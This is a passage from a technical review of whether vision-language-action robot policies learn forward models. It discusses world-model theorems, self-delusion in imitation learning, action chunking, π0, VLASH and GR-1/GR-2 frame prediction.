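This argument does not apply to an agent that optimises only the next step. If the robot just has to maximise the chance that the cup is in its gripper a moment later, it needs to know only that grasping works better than releasing. It would make the same choice whether grasping succeeded 20% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer any limits on the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

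They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals built from up to 50 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's competence condition. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that a policy trained without one would acquire one.

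### Whether the theorem covers a behaviour-cloned VLA

The main obstacle to applying the theorem to VLAs is the kind of goal it requires. A VLA learns from a limited set of instructions, which are unlikely to include bets on its own success rate. Having many instructions doesn't help much. The *Interactive Language* policy handled 87,000, but they all concerned pushing blocks around a table. Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small subset of the possible goals, and they expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work. A set of ordinary household instructions would make the theorem much more applicable to VLAs, but the paper leaves the search for such sets to future work.

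Matching a demonstrator's actions also does not guarantee any particular δ, and a high average success rate on tested instructions does not show how the policy compares with the best possible one on other goals. Training scores VLAs' outputs step by step, but the actions they copy come from people pursuing longer goals, so VLAs are not simply exempt as one-step agents.

The physical world doesn't fit the other assumptions well either. No action restores a broken cup, so some states can't be reached from others, and a wrist camera never shows the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to policies that choose at random, as many VLAs do. For random policies, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the two-bet example shows why. A robot that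 tossed a coin to choose between the bets would succeed half the time for every k, which is always at least half as good as the best policy, but its choices would contain no information about grasping.

The theorem therefore does not show whether a behaviour-cloned VLA has a forward model. A policy can fail the theorem's conditions and still have learned a great deal about the effects of its actions.

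### Extracting a model and using one

Even a VLA that met every condition might not use the model an observer could extract from it. Suppose an engineer calculates the better bet for each k and stores the answers in a table, with "release" for k up to 6 and "grasp" from 7. If a robot looks up its first action in this table, the observer can recover the same estimate of 0.65, because the table preserves enough of the engineer's calculation, even though the robot never calculates the chance of a successful grasp.

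Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they make no claim about whether the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. Their theorem could help with at most the first two of AE-2's four questions, whether there are predictions that depend on the action and whether they concern sensory effects. It doesn't settle the other two, whether the policy computes such predictions at run time and whether it uses them to interpret what it senses.

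Virgo and colleagues go further and make the observer part of the definition. They study deterministic systems and count an agent as a good regulator if, from suitable starting states, it and its environment stay within a set of good states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it receives input. These beliefs may be trivial, though. If a robot keeps a cup safe by never moving, an observer could describe it as permanently believing that the cup is somewhere safe. Virgo and colleagues accept this and regard the model as something the observer attributes to the system, although the patterns that make the attribution possible are real. Having a model in this sense is far too easy to count as meeting AE-2.

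Showing that a policy uses a model takes evidence from inside the network. Researchers can look for predictions in the network's activity, then alter that activity to see whether the actions change accordingly. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) looked for such predictions in one VLA. These methods could also find models that tests based on a policy's choices between bets would miss, since a robot might predict grasps accurately but plan too badly for its choices to reveal much.

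### Taking one's own actions as evidence

The arguments so far assume a competent agent and derive what it must have learned. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from the training data and shows that a network can predict an expert's actions perfectly and still go wrong when it acts in the expert's place.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the network acts by sampling from its prediction of the expert's choice, it picks a box at random. After picking box 1, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though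 the true chance is 0.5.

Write θ for the location of the prize, a for the chosen box and o for what is inside. The network computes the first of these probabilities when it should compute the second:

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) × P(θ)

The notation do(a) marks an *intervention*, an action set from outside instead of by its usual causes. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because the prize's location determined that choice. The network chose without information about the location, so its choice provides no such evidence.

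Later observations may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated an imitator playing a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator starts by giving every arm a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as if the expert had made it, the pull alone raises arm 3's chance to 60%, and the loss then lowers it only to 33%, which is still higher than before the pull. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the chance falls to 8%. In one simulated run, an imitator that made this mistake pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, though arm 1 was the best. Imitators that treated their actions as interventions explored more and moved towards arm 1.

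### Learning action effects from demonstrations

The remedy is for the imitator to learn from the results of its own actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the efference copy in animals. A trained network has no explicit θ in its calculations, so the correction has to come from the training, through a procedure they call *counterfactual teaching*:

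1. The network predicts the expert's next action.
2. It samples an action from that prediction and carries it out.
3. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability of that answer.
4. The next observation follows from the network's own action, and the network learns to predict it in the usual way.

During this training, the network's own past actions carry no hidden information about θ, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about θ. The procedure resembles DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the situations that a learner's own actions lead to. DAgger was designed for a different problem, the learner's errors in unfamiliar situations, and its advantage shrinks as the learner's predictions improve. Self-delusion, however, persists even with unlimited data and a perfect predictor of the expert.

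Ordinary behaviour cloning uses only the recordings. If the network picks a different action from the demonstrator's, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the network's action might come from a situation with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues consider learning to imitate from demonstrations alone an open problem in general, and think solving it requires assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

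Leaving past actions out of the policy's input does not fully solve the problem. If demonstrators moved towards the left drawer only when they knew the cup was inside, an image of the gripper near that drawer gives the same misleading evidence that the cup is there. A policy that receives its past actions may also learn simply to repeat them.

The same problem affects a forward model trained on demonstrations. Suppose half the mugs on a table are full, the camera images don't show which, and lifting a full mug quickly spills it 80% of the time. The demonstrators know which mugs are full and lift those slowly. In the recordings a fast lift never causes a spill, so the model learns a spill probability of zero for fast lifts. The probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for a robot that lifts mugs quickly without knowing what is in them. More recordings of the same kind would only make the model more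 confident in the wrong answer.

The error arises when something hidden from the robot influences both the demonstrator's choice and the result. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible where the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. It is also unlikely to arise for the most basic sensory effects. A 2 cm movement of the wrist camera shifts the image of a stationary cup by the same amount whatever the demonstrator knew about its contents. A network can therefore learn the regularities that matter most for AE-2 from demonstrations, even where they lead it to predict spills incorrectly.

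## What the design of reactive policies allows

A network can learn from demonstrations how moving a camera shifts the image. Whether it can use that knowledge depends on what inputs it receives, when it receives them and what it outputs. Most VLAs, apart from those trained to predict future frames, are *reactive policies*, which turn the current observation directly into actions. This design rules out some uses of a forward model but not others.

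### Movements as tokens

RT-2 and OpenVLA output movements the way a language model outputs text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) introduced the method, and *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024) adopted it for a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Both divide the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and give each bin its own *token*, the unit a language model outputs. If sideways movements span 5.12 cm, each bin covers 0.2 mm.

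OpenVLA receives one camera image and an instruction, and outputs seven tokens in sequence, one for each number in the action. Each token can depend on the ones before it, so the vertical movement can depend on the sideways movement already chosen. The training loss covers only these action tokens. On a high-end consumer graphics card, the model produces about six actions a second, using a new image each time and carrying nothing over from the previous action.

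### Chunks of actions

Generating tokens one at a time is slow. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* that OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds per action on an A100, a data-centre chip, so a sequence of 25 actions would take about eight seconds. Many other policies output an *action chunk*, a sequence of future actions, all at once.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a policy of this kind called ACT. It receives images from four cameras and the joint positions of two arms, and outputs target joint positions for a fixed number of steps, such as the next 100. Zhao and colleagues chose not to predict the environment. Predicting how a small condiment cup will tip and bend involves complex physics, whereas a policy can respond to wherever the cup and its lid are. They call learning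 such a policy "much simpler than modeling the whole environment".

Diffusion Policy, from Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, starts with a chunk of random numbers and removes the noise step by step. *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024) gives the rule for one step:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α (Aᵏ − γ ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + fresh noise)

Aᵏ is the chunk with k steps still to go, O is the observation, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in the chunk, and α and γ are constants. An earlier method, Diffuser, generated future states together with the actions. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) explains that this is not feasible when the states include camera images, because images contain too many numbers. Diffusion Policy therefore generates only the actions, without predicting future states, and treats the images as a fixed input.

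### How π0 refines a chunk

π0 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, combined a vision-language network with an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that handles joint angles and actions. The action expert uses *flow matching*, which moves random noise step by step along a learned velocity field until it becomes a chunk of 50 actions. The later models π0.5 and π0.6 also generate actions this way.

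To train it, the computer takes a recorded chunk A and random noise ε, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture, the observation o and τ, and outputs a velocity v. Training minimises the average of

‖v(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

so v learns to point from the noise towards the demonstrator's actions. (The π0 paper prints this difference with its sign reversed, which would not work with the sampling rule below.) When controlling a robot, π0 starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and repeats one update ten times:

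A^(τ+0.1) = A^τ + 0.1 × v(A^τ, o, τ)

Suppose every demonstrator moved 2 cm to the right at this point, and the random starting value is −1 cm. The ideal velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3, so each of the ten steps adds 0.3 cm. The value goes from −1 to −0.7, then −0.4, and eventually reaches 2. The values before 2 are intermediate results in computing one command, and the arm does not move through them. The network finishes all ten steps in 27 milliseconds without taking in a new image.

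At each step, π0 receives an observation and a draft of the actions, which are the inputs a forward model p(o' | o, a) would need, but it outputs only a change to the actions, not a predicted observation. Black and colleagues designed the network so that the image and instruction tokens receive no information from the action tokens. If π0 estimates how a draft action would change the view, it must therefore do so in the action expert, which has about 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters.

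A network can output a 50-action chunk without predicting the effects of its actions. The thirtieth action has to suit the arm's position after the first 29, and the network could meet this requirement either by predicting that position or by learning directly what demonstrators did 30 steps after similar images. Both solutions reduce the loss equally.

### How long a robot acts on one image

A robot that carries out n actions from a chunk at f actions per second goes n/f seconds before a new image can affect its movements, plus the time it takes to compute the next chunk. Published settings give these values:

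| Policy | Actions carried out per image | Actions per second | Time on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | about 6 | 0.17 s |
| π0, most robots | 25 | 50 | 0.5 s |
| π0, UR5e and Franka arms | 16 | 20 | 0.8 s |
| ACT, full chunks of 100 | 100 | 50 | 2 s |

π0 carries out these actions in *open-loop execution*, meaning that no new observation changes them. It takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk, so when the last of 25 actions begins, the image behind it is about 0.55 seconds old.

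A robot can take slightly longer than that to react. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a change that happens just after the camera takes a picture. The robot finishes computing a chunk from the old image, carries it out, and then computes a chunk from a new image. For π0.5 on a fast chip, this takes 23 + 500 + 23 = 546 milliseconds. Zhang and Deng describe the policy as "blind for the executed part of each chunk". The motor controllers still receive joint readings during that part, but they push towards the commanded positions even if those positions are no longer appropriate.

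ACT usually lessens this by computing a new chunk at every step and averaging all the predictions for the current moment. But the oldest prediction gets the most weight, so with chunks of 100 actions, the newest image contributes at most 1% of the current command. Black and colleagues tried such averaging with π0 and dropped it because it hurt performance.

### Why chunking helps imitation

Surprisingly, robots do better when they ignore new images for so long. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly with longer chunks. One explanation they offered is that small copying errors take a robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors, and a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make these errors. The other is that people pause during demonstrations,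 and a single image doesn't show how long a pause has lasted.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested these explanations with a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step from an image several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks, single actions based on the current image succeeded 69% of the time, chunks 89% and the delayed policy 94%. The old images also predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the current ones did, and images from ten steps earlier worked best. In one task, people paused when they reached a drawer handle, and only the older image showed that the gripper had been there long enough to start pulling.

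Older images also come from a time when fewer errors had built up. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, Lazzati and colleagues prove that a policy acting on the current state can multiply its copying errors by a factor on the order of 2^H over H steps. Chunks or delays of k steps limit the factor to the order of (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 20 and k = 10, 2^H is about a million and (k + 1)^(H/k) is 121.

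Delay doesn't fully explain chunking's advantage. On a tool-hanging task, chunking succeeded 75% of the time and the best delayed policy 52%. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 72%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy also works like an ensemble of policies, because it has learned to predict each action from many different earlier images.

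These results weaken the argument that skilful action on old images is a sign of a forward model in a VLA. The argument could draw support from Friedrich and colleagues' simulations, in which a controller with late observations benefited from a model that added the effects of its recent commands. But Lazzati and colleagues' delayed policy received no recent commands, and it could learn what people did ten steps after a given image. The tasks were also forgiving, since little in these scenes changes unless the robot changes it.

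### What a single image leaves out

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) confirms that OpenVLA receives no earlier frames. The model also receives no past actions, and nothing it computes at one step carries over to the next.

In the pushed-cup example, the image after the robot's 2 cm movement is identical to one taken after a 1 cm movement with a cup that stayed still. Because its inputs are the same in both cases, OpenVLA assigns the same probabilities to its next actions, however much the network has learned. It may have predicted a 40-pixel shift while choosing the movement, but it retains neither the prediction nor the command when the new image arrives. π0 also receives the current joint angles, but without the earlier angles or the command, it cannot determine how far the arm has just moved or was supposed to move.

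A reactive policy can't compare a predicted sensory input with the one that followed. It could still use a forward model within a single step, for example to estimate where a draft action would put the gripper.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give an example of what such a policy may miss. A gripper closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grip was unsuitable or the movement came too late. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence from each part of the system, and a policy that keeps no record of its commands lacks some of it.

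### Why developers left out history

Adding past images and actions to a policy's input can make imitation worse. The policy can learn to act on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it, a problem called *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a car with a dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. A network that imitates the driver can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian ahead. This fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

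The demonstrator's previous action is a signal of this kind that a network is especially likely to rely on. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the result the *copycat problem*. Suppose a recording shows an arm that keeps still for 100 steps and then moves steadily for 100. A network that always repeats the last action makes only one mistake, at the step where the arm starts to move, but a robot controlled by this network would never start moving. Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't fully prevent this, because a network can often infer them from a series of images.

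Zhao and colleagues present chunking as a way to reproduce pauses without the causal confusion that using history can cause. Lazzati and colleagues also report that policies that use history usually perform very poorly, but attribute this to a shortage of data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a few dozen demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of them. Causal confusion and the shortage of data may both contribute to the poor performance.

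A policy needs a record of its own commands to learn what they do and to check the results. But behaviour cloning also rewards the network for largely copying its next command from that record instead of responding to what it observes, which is known as the copycat problem.

Some newer policies restore part of the missing history. *MemoryVLA* (2025) stores summaries of earlier observations and retrieves the relevant ones for each decision, and *ContextVLA* (2025) compresses past frames into a single token. A network can use past frames to detect that something moved, but it also needs the last command, or a way to infer it, to detect that the movement differed from what that command should have caused.

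Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often have the opposite fault and make too little use of past actions. To correct this, they train the policy to output its past actions along with the future ones. Recovering past actions from a series of images is close to what an inverse dynamics model does, so this training gives the network information that a comparison would need, but it doesn't train the network to predict an image.

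### Committed actions as input

Large networks take so long to compute a chunk of actions that the robot must either wait or keep moving. If it keeps moving, the new chunk is based on an image taken before its latest movements. This can make control unstable, and the new chunk may conflict with the old one. For example, the old chunk might take the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it. Switching between them would then make the arm jerk, and averaging them would send it into the obstacle.

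*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduces *real-time chunking* to solve this. In the paper's tests with π0.5, a new chunk took about six control steps to arrive, so the robot would carry out six more actions from the old chunk in the meantime. The method holds these six fixed and generates the rest to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished chunk as A^τ + (1 − τ)v, measures how far the beginning differs from the six committed actions, and adjusts the velocity v to reduce the difference. This comparison involves only actions, not sensations. Later actions from the old chunk also influence the new one, but with decreasing weight, so the new image can still change the later actions.

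This correction takes extra computing time at every step. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the network to continue from committed actions. During training, the network receives the first d actions of a recorded chunk without noise, and the loss covers only the remaining ones. It learns p(later actions | o, first d actions), with d chosen at random for each example. The later actions of the old chunk no longer influence the new one, and *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores that influence in a softer form.

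A policy trained this way has an efference copy, because it receives its own commands before their effects reach the camera. Suppose the image shows a cup 10 cm ahead and the committed actions will move the gripper 4 cm. The remaining actions should then cover 6 cm, or 8 cm if the committed ones cover only 2 cm. Training on the recordings rewards the network for making this adjustment, and so for taking account of where its commands will lead. But the network can do this by adding up the commands, without predicting how the cup will look from the new position. It might also use the copycat shortcut and just continue the committed movement smoothly.

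### Rolling the robot's state forward

Tang and colleagues' method, VLASH, tells the network where the robot will be when the new chunk begins. If the gripper is at 20 cm and two committed actions will each move it 2 cm, VLASH enters 24 cm as the current position:

s₃ = s₁ + a₁ + a₂

If the actions are target positions instead of movements, VLASH uses the last committed target as the position input, still paired with the old camera image. Tang and colleagues found that VLAs tend to make little use of the position they receive, so they also fine-tuned the network on images paired with positions and actions from slightly later in the same recording.

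The method made a large difference in fast tasks. A robot using VLASH returned 11 of 20 ping-pong serves from a person. It returned none with real-time chunking, and none when it computed while moving but without the roll-forward. The last comparison suggests that speed alone doesn't explain the gain, though it doesn't separate the effect of the roll-forward from that of the fine-tuning. In a simulated benchmark with a four-step delay, VLASH raised the success rate from 51% to 82%. For that test, Tang and colleagues predicted the robot's state by running the simulator forward, so the result shows the value of a good prediction more than that of simple addition.

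By the definition used here, the roll-forward is a small forward model of the body. It takes the current state and a specified series of commands, and returns the joint or gripper position that the robot's sensors should report next. It has the same form as the part of Friedrich and colleagues' equation that adds each command's effect to the estimated state. The robot uses the result at run time to steer its movements rather than to choose among plans. When the commands are target positions, the efference copy and the expected reading are the same number.

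But it is a very limited model. A programmer wrote the rule, so the network did not learn it. The rule also assumes that the arm always moves as commanded. If an obstacle stops the gripper at 21 cm, VLASH still enters 24 cm. The next reading replaces the wrong estimate, but VLASH does not compare the two, so it does not use the 3 cm difference to detect the collision.

The roll-forward also leaves out vision, and Tang and colleagues treat the future view as unknown. With a fixed camera this matters little, because the cup stays in the same place in the image while the arm moves. With a wrist camera, the network has to combine an image taken from one position with a reading for another position. It may learn to correct for the difference during fine-tuning. That correction would be a more interesting forward model, because it would be learned and would involve vision.

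### Acting ahead of feedback

A robot that carries out 25 actions without using a new image could still be using a forward model. In people, forward models are useful for fast movements because feedback comes too late. A flick of the wrist that takes 100 milliseconds is over before the person could correct it by sight. Touch is faster, but Zhang and Deng report that even the reflex that tightens a slipping grip takes about 75 milliseconds. Tang and colleagues also compare VLASH to people, who act on slightly outdated views while anticipating where their own bodies will be.

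The parallel with the cerebellum is limited. On the forward-model account, the brain keeps predicting during a movement and can adjust it under way. A VLA that computes a chunk of actions and then executes it finishes computing before the arm moves, so any prediction it made may have shaped the choice of actions but can't adjust them afterwards. Computing the next chunk while the arm moves removes the idle time, but a network without memory still has no earlier prediction to compare with the new image.

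## Training policies to predict future frames

The recordings used for behaviour cloning also contain the images that followed each action, so developers can train a policy to predict those images without collecting new data. The policy is then trained to predict both the demonstrator's action and a later camera frame. ByteDance built GR-1 and GR-2 this way. Their predicted frames often match what happens next, but a passive video predictor can also achieve this. To tell whether a network has learned a forward model, one has to check whether its prediction depends on the robot's next action.

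### How GR-1 produces an action and a frame

*Unleashing Large-Scale Video Generative Pre-training for Visual Robot Manipulation* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2023) introduced GR-1, a transformer with 195 million parameters. It receives the instruction and the last ten steps of camera images and robot states. Each robot state gives the gripper's position and orientation and whether it is open. GR-1 does not receive past actions, though it could estimate past movements from the series of gripper positions.

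Each step's input ends with two kinds of learned *query token*, placeholders where the network computes its outputs. The observation tokens become the predicted frames, one for a fixed camera and one for the camera on the gripper. The action token becomes an arm movement and a command to open or close the gripper.

Wu and colleagues mask both kinds of query token, so no other token can take information from them. The action token cannot use the predicted frame, and the observation tokens cannot use the chosen action. Deleting the observation tokens from a trained GR-1 would therefore leave its actions unchanged. Wu and colleagues call the video prediction a potential "strong guide" for actions, but with these masks it can guide them only through training, when the frame loss changes the processing of images, states and instruction that both outputs depend on.

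Training has two phases. In the first, GR-1 learns only to predict video. The data are 800,000 three-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person recordings of people handling objects, each with a written description. The network learns to predict the frame a third of a second ahead, and there is no action token yet. In the second phase, Wu and colleagues fine-tune GR-1 on robot demonstrations with the loss

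L = L_arm + L_gripper + L_video

The first two terms penalise differences from the demonstrator's arm movement and gripper command. L_video is the mean squared pixel difference between the predicted frame and the frame recorded three steps later.

### How much frame prediction helps

In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a robot arm at a desk with blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and lights has to carry out five instructions in a row. GR-1 completed 4.21 of the five on average, while the best of four earlier methods completed 3.06. Wu and colleagues also trained versions without video pretraining, and versions without any frame prediction:

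| Training data | Actions only | Actions and frames | Actions and frames, after video pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four environments | 3.33 | 3.82 | 4.21 |
| Three environments, tested in the fourth | 2.40 | 2.65 | 3.06 |
| A tenth of the data | 1.04 | 1.52 | 2.00 |

Frame prediction and pretraining each helped in all three settings. But with the two larger training sets, the version trained only on actions already did better than the earlier methods. In the unfamiliar environment, that version completed 2.40 tasks, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method, so most of GR-1's advantage there did not come from predicting frames.

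The gains were largest for tasks with blocks. The complete GR-1 stacked blocks in 80% of attempts and the actions-only version in 46%, whereas both opened the drawer almost every time. Wu and colleagues note that the robot has to grasp the correct block before doing anything else with it. A network might get better at this by predicting the effects of its movements, or simply by recognising the blocks better, and we can't tell which from success rates.

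On a real robot, GR-1 moved familiar objects successfully in 79% of trials, compared with 27% for RT-1, an earlier policy from Google. In the ablation on a real pick-and-place task, however, the version that predicted frames without video pretraining did worse than the version that predicted no frames, so adding a prediction loss does not reliably improve a policy. Wu and colleagues suggest that the frame-predicting version's predictions may have been less robust.

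How far ahead the network predicts also matters. Without pretraining, GR-1 completed 3.61 tasks when it predicted one step ahead, 3.82 at three steps and 3.67 at five. Wu and colleagues think one step is too short because consecutive frames look nearly the same. But predicting one step ahead has an advantage for learning a forward model, because a single action leads to the next frame. The frame three steps ahead also depends on two later actions, which GR-1 has not yet output.

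### GR-2 and its successors

*GR-2* (Cheang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) increased the pretraining data to 38 million video clips, mostly of people but with some robot recordings. The model converts each image into discrete tokens and learns to predict the tokens of the next frame. After fine-tuning on robot demonstrations, it takes the instruction, past images and past robot states, and outputs the next frame and an action chunk.

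GR-2 succeeded in 97.7% of trials across 105 real-world tasks and completed an average of 4.64 of five instructions on CALVIN. Cheang and colleagues did not train a version without frame prediction. They changed the image format from GR-1 and replaced single actions with chunks (short sequences of actions), so it's unclear how much of the improvement over GR-1 came from better video prediction.

ByteDance then dropped frame prediction. According to the *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025), GR-3 starts from a pretrained vision-language network and learns its actions by flow matching, as π0 does. It also trains on tasks such as captioning images and answering questions about them. Besides actions, the only thing it learns to predict on robot data is whether the task is ongoing, finished or impossible. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) lists GR-3 among models related to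 GR-1 that predict future observations, but GR-3's loss has no term for future frames. The *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model, for robots with human-like hands, which also starts from a vision-language network. ByteDance compared GR-3 with π0 but not with a version that predicted frames, so its decision isn't evidence that frame prediction had stopped being useful.

### The demonstrator's typical future

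Cheang and colleagues compared GR-2's generated videos with what the robot then did and found they matched closely. They concluded that the model generates actions to "replay" its predicted video. But both outputs imitate the same demonstrations. If demonstrators nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, the video and the movement will match even if neither influences the other.

Neither GR-1 nor GR-2 receives a candidate action as input, so the frame loss trains them in passive video prediction, p(o' | o, l). Here o stands for the history of images and robot states. The network learns what usually follows when a demonstrator with this instruction is in this situation. How much this differs from a forward model depends on how predictable the demonstrators are. Suppose they choose the action a* with probability q. Then

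p(o' | o, l) = q × p(o' | o, a*) + (1 − q) × r(o')

where r(o') is the average prediction for all the other actions. The probability of any outcome therefore differs from the forward model's prediction for a* by at most 1 − q. If 95% of demonstrators do the same thing, the difference is at most 0.05.

In the cup example, suppose every demonstrator moves the wrist camera 2 cm to the right. The passive predictor then predicts that the cup's image will shift 40 pixels to the left, just as a forward model would for a 2 cm command. If someone pushes the cup and the image shifts only 20 pixels, both predictions are wrong by 20 pixels. Many demonstrations may be nearly this uniform, because the instruction and recent images often leave only one sensible movement. As long as the robot does what the demonstrators did, a passive predictor can substitute for a forward model.

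A forward model and a passive predictor give different predictions when the robot does something else. Suppose it moves only 1 cm, as commanded, and nobody touches the cup. The forward model predicts a shift of 20 pixels, which matches what the camera records. The passive predictor still predicts 40 pixels. Its error is the same as when someone pushed the cup, so it cannot distinguish a change in the robot's own behaviour from an outside disturbance. Butlin and colleagues expect an embodied system to make this distinction.

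The difference also appears when demonstrators vary. If half of them move 1 cm and half move 2 cm, GR-1 minimises its squared pixel error by predicting roughly the average of the two resulting images. The cup appears with doubled edges, one outline shifted by 20 pixels and the other by 40. For small errors, GR-1's action loss is also lowest at the average, so the robot moves 1.5 cm and the real outline ends up between the two predicted ones. The predicted frame is therefore wrong for the action that the same network outputs.

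GR-2 can avoid the blur because it outputs image tokens, so it can generate one of the two outcomes. But it isn't given an action that determines which one. If its predicted frame and its action agree, either the frame influenced the action or some earlier computation determined both.

### Whether frames and actions share a representation

Frame prediction may teach a network about the visual effects of the robot's movements even when those movements are not among its inputs. The predicted frames show the robot's own arm, and the entire view from the gripper camera shifts when the arm moves. To predict these frames, the network has to work out how the arm is about to move, which is most of what it needs to choose an action. A network that outputs both frames and actions could work out the movement once and use it for both. It would then predict the visual effect of an intended movement, much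 as a forward model does, although it would represent the movement internally instead of receiving it as an input.

Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. *PreWAM* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to output actions and to predict features of future frames. The tokens used for the visual prediction did not receive the robot's actions. *PreWAM* then trained a *probe*, a small model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, to estimate the gripper's displacement from these tokens. The probe's average error was 17 to 18 mm, compared with 55 mm for always guessing the average displacement, so the tokens contain information about the robot's movement.

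But a passive predictor would contain this information too, because it also has to estimate what the demonstrator will do. The argument also requires that the same estimate determine both the frame and the action, so that changing it would change both. The two losses encourage this but do not require it, because a network with enough capacity can learn separate computations from the images to the action and to the future frame. In GR-1, any shared computation must happen before the query tokens, since these can't exchange information.

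Human video weakens the argument further. In *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that such video records no robot commands, that human hands move differently from robot grippers, and that images alone do not fully determine the forces involved. GR-1 learns to predict how the view shifts when someone in an Ego4D clip turns their head, without any record of the command that caused the shift.

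Yet pretraining on these clips raised GR-1's CALVIN score from 3.82 to 4.21, nearly as much as frame prediction on the robot data had added. GR-1 had no robot body or action output during this phase, so it could not have learned the effects of its own commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that it learned to connect words with images of what they describe in different surroundings. It may also have learned how objects behave when someone handles them. The benefit of predicting robot frames could come largely from the same kind of knowledge.

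Human video could still teach a network part of a forward model. It shows how a scene changes when the camera moves and how a hand hides whatever is behind it. Having learned these patterns, the network might need only a modest number of robot demonstrations to connect them with the robot's movements. GR-1's results are compatible with this, but its experiments didn't test it.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

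A policy that predicts pixels has to learn a lot about textures and lighting that it doesn't need in order to act. Many newer policies predict compressed features of the future instead. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues call the simplest version *implicit future alignment*. Its loss is

L = L_action + λ × [1 − cos(MLP(x), z)]

Here x is the policy's internal representation of the current image, taken from partway through the vision-language network. The MLP is a small network that predicts z from x, where z contains the features that a separate image encoder extracts from the recorded future frames. The cosine is 1 when the prediction and z point in the same direction, and λ sets the weight of the prediction loss. The encoder is frozen, so training cannot make the task trivial by giving every image the same features.

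The prediction serves only as an auxiliary loss during training. It does not take the demonstrator's action as an input, and developers discard the MLP before deployment. The deployed policy therefore has the same structure as one trained only on actions, but different weights.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Ma and colleagues found that the added loss raised the success rate from 96.7% to 98.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the tasks in seven ways, the rate rose from 71.8% to 74.1%. The gains were largest when the camera had moved (9.8 percentage points) or the images were noisy (6.5 points), while success fell by nearly 2 points when the robot or the wording of the instruction had changed. The added loss seems to have improved the policy's vision more than its model of its actions' effects.

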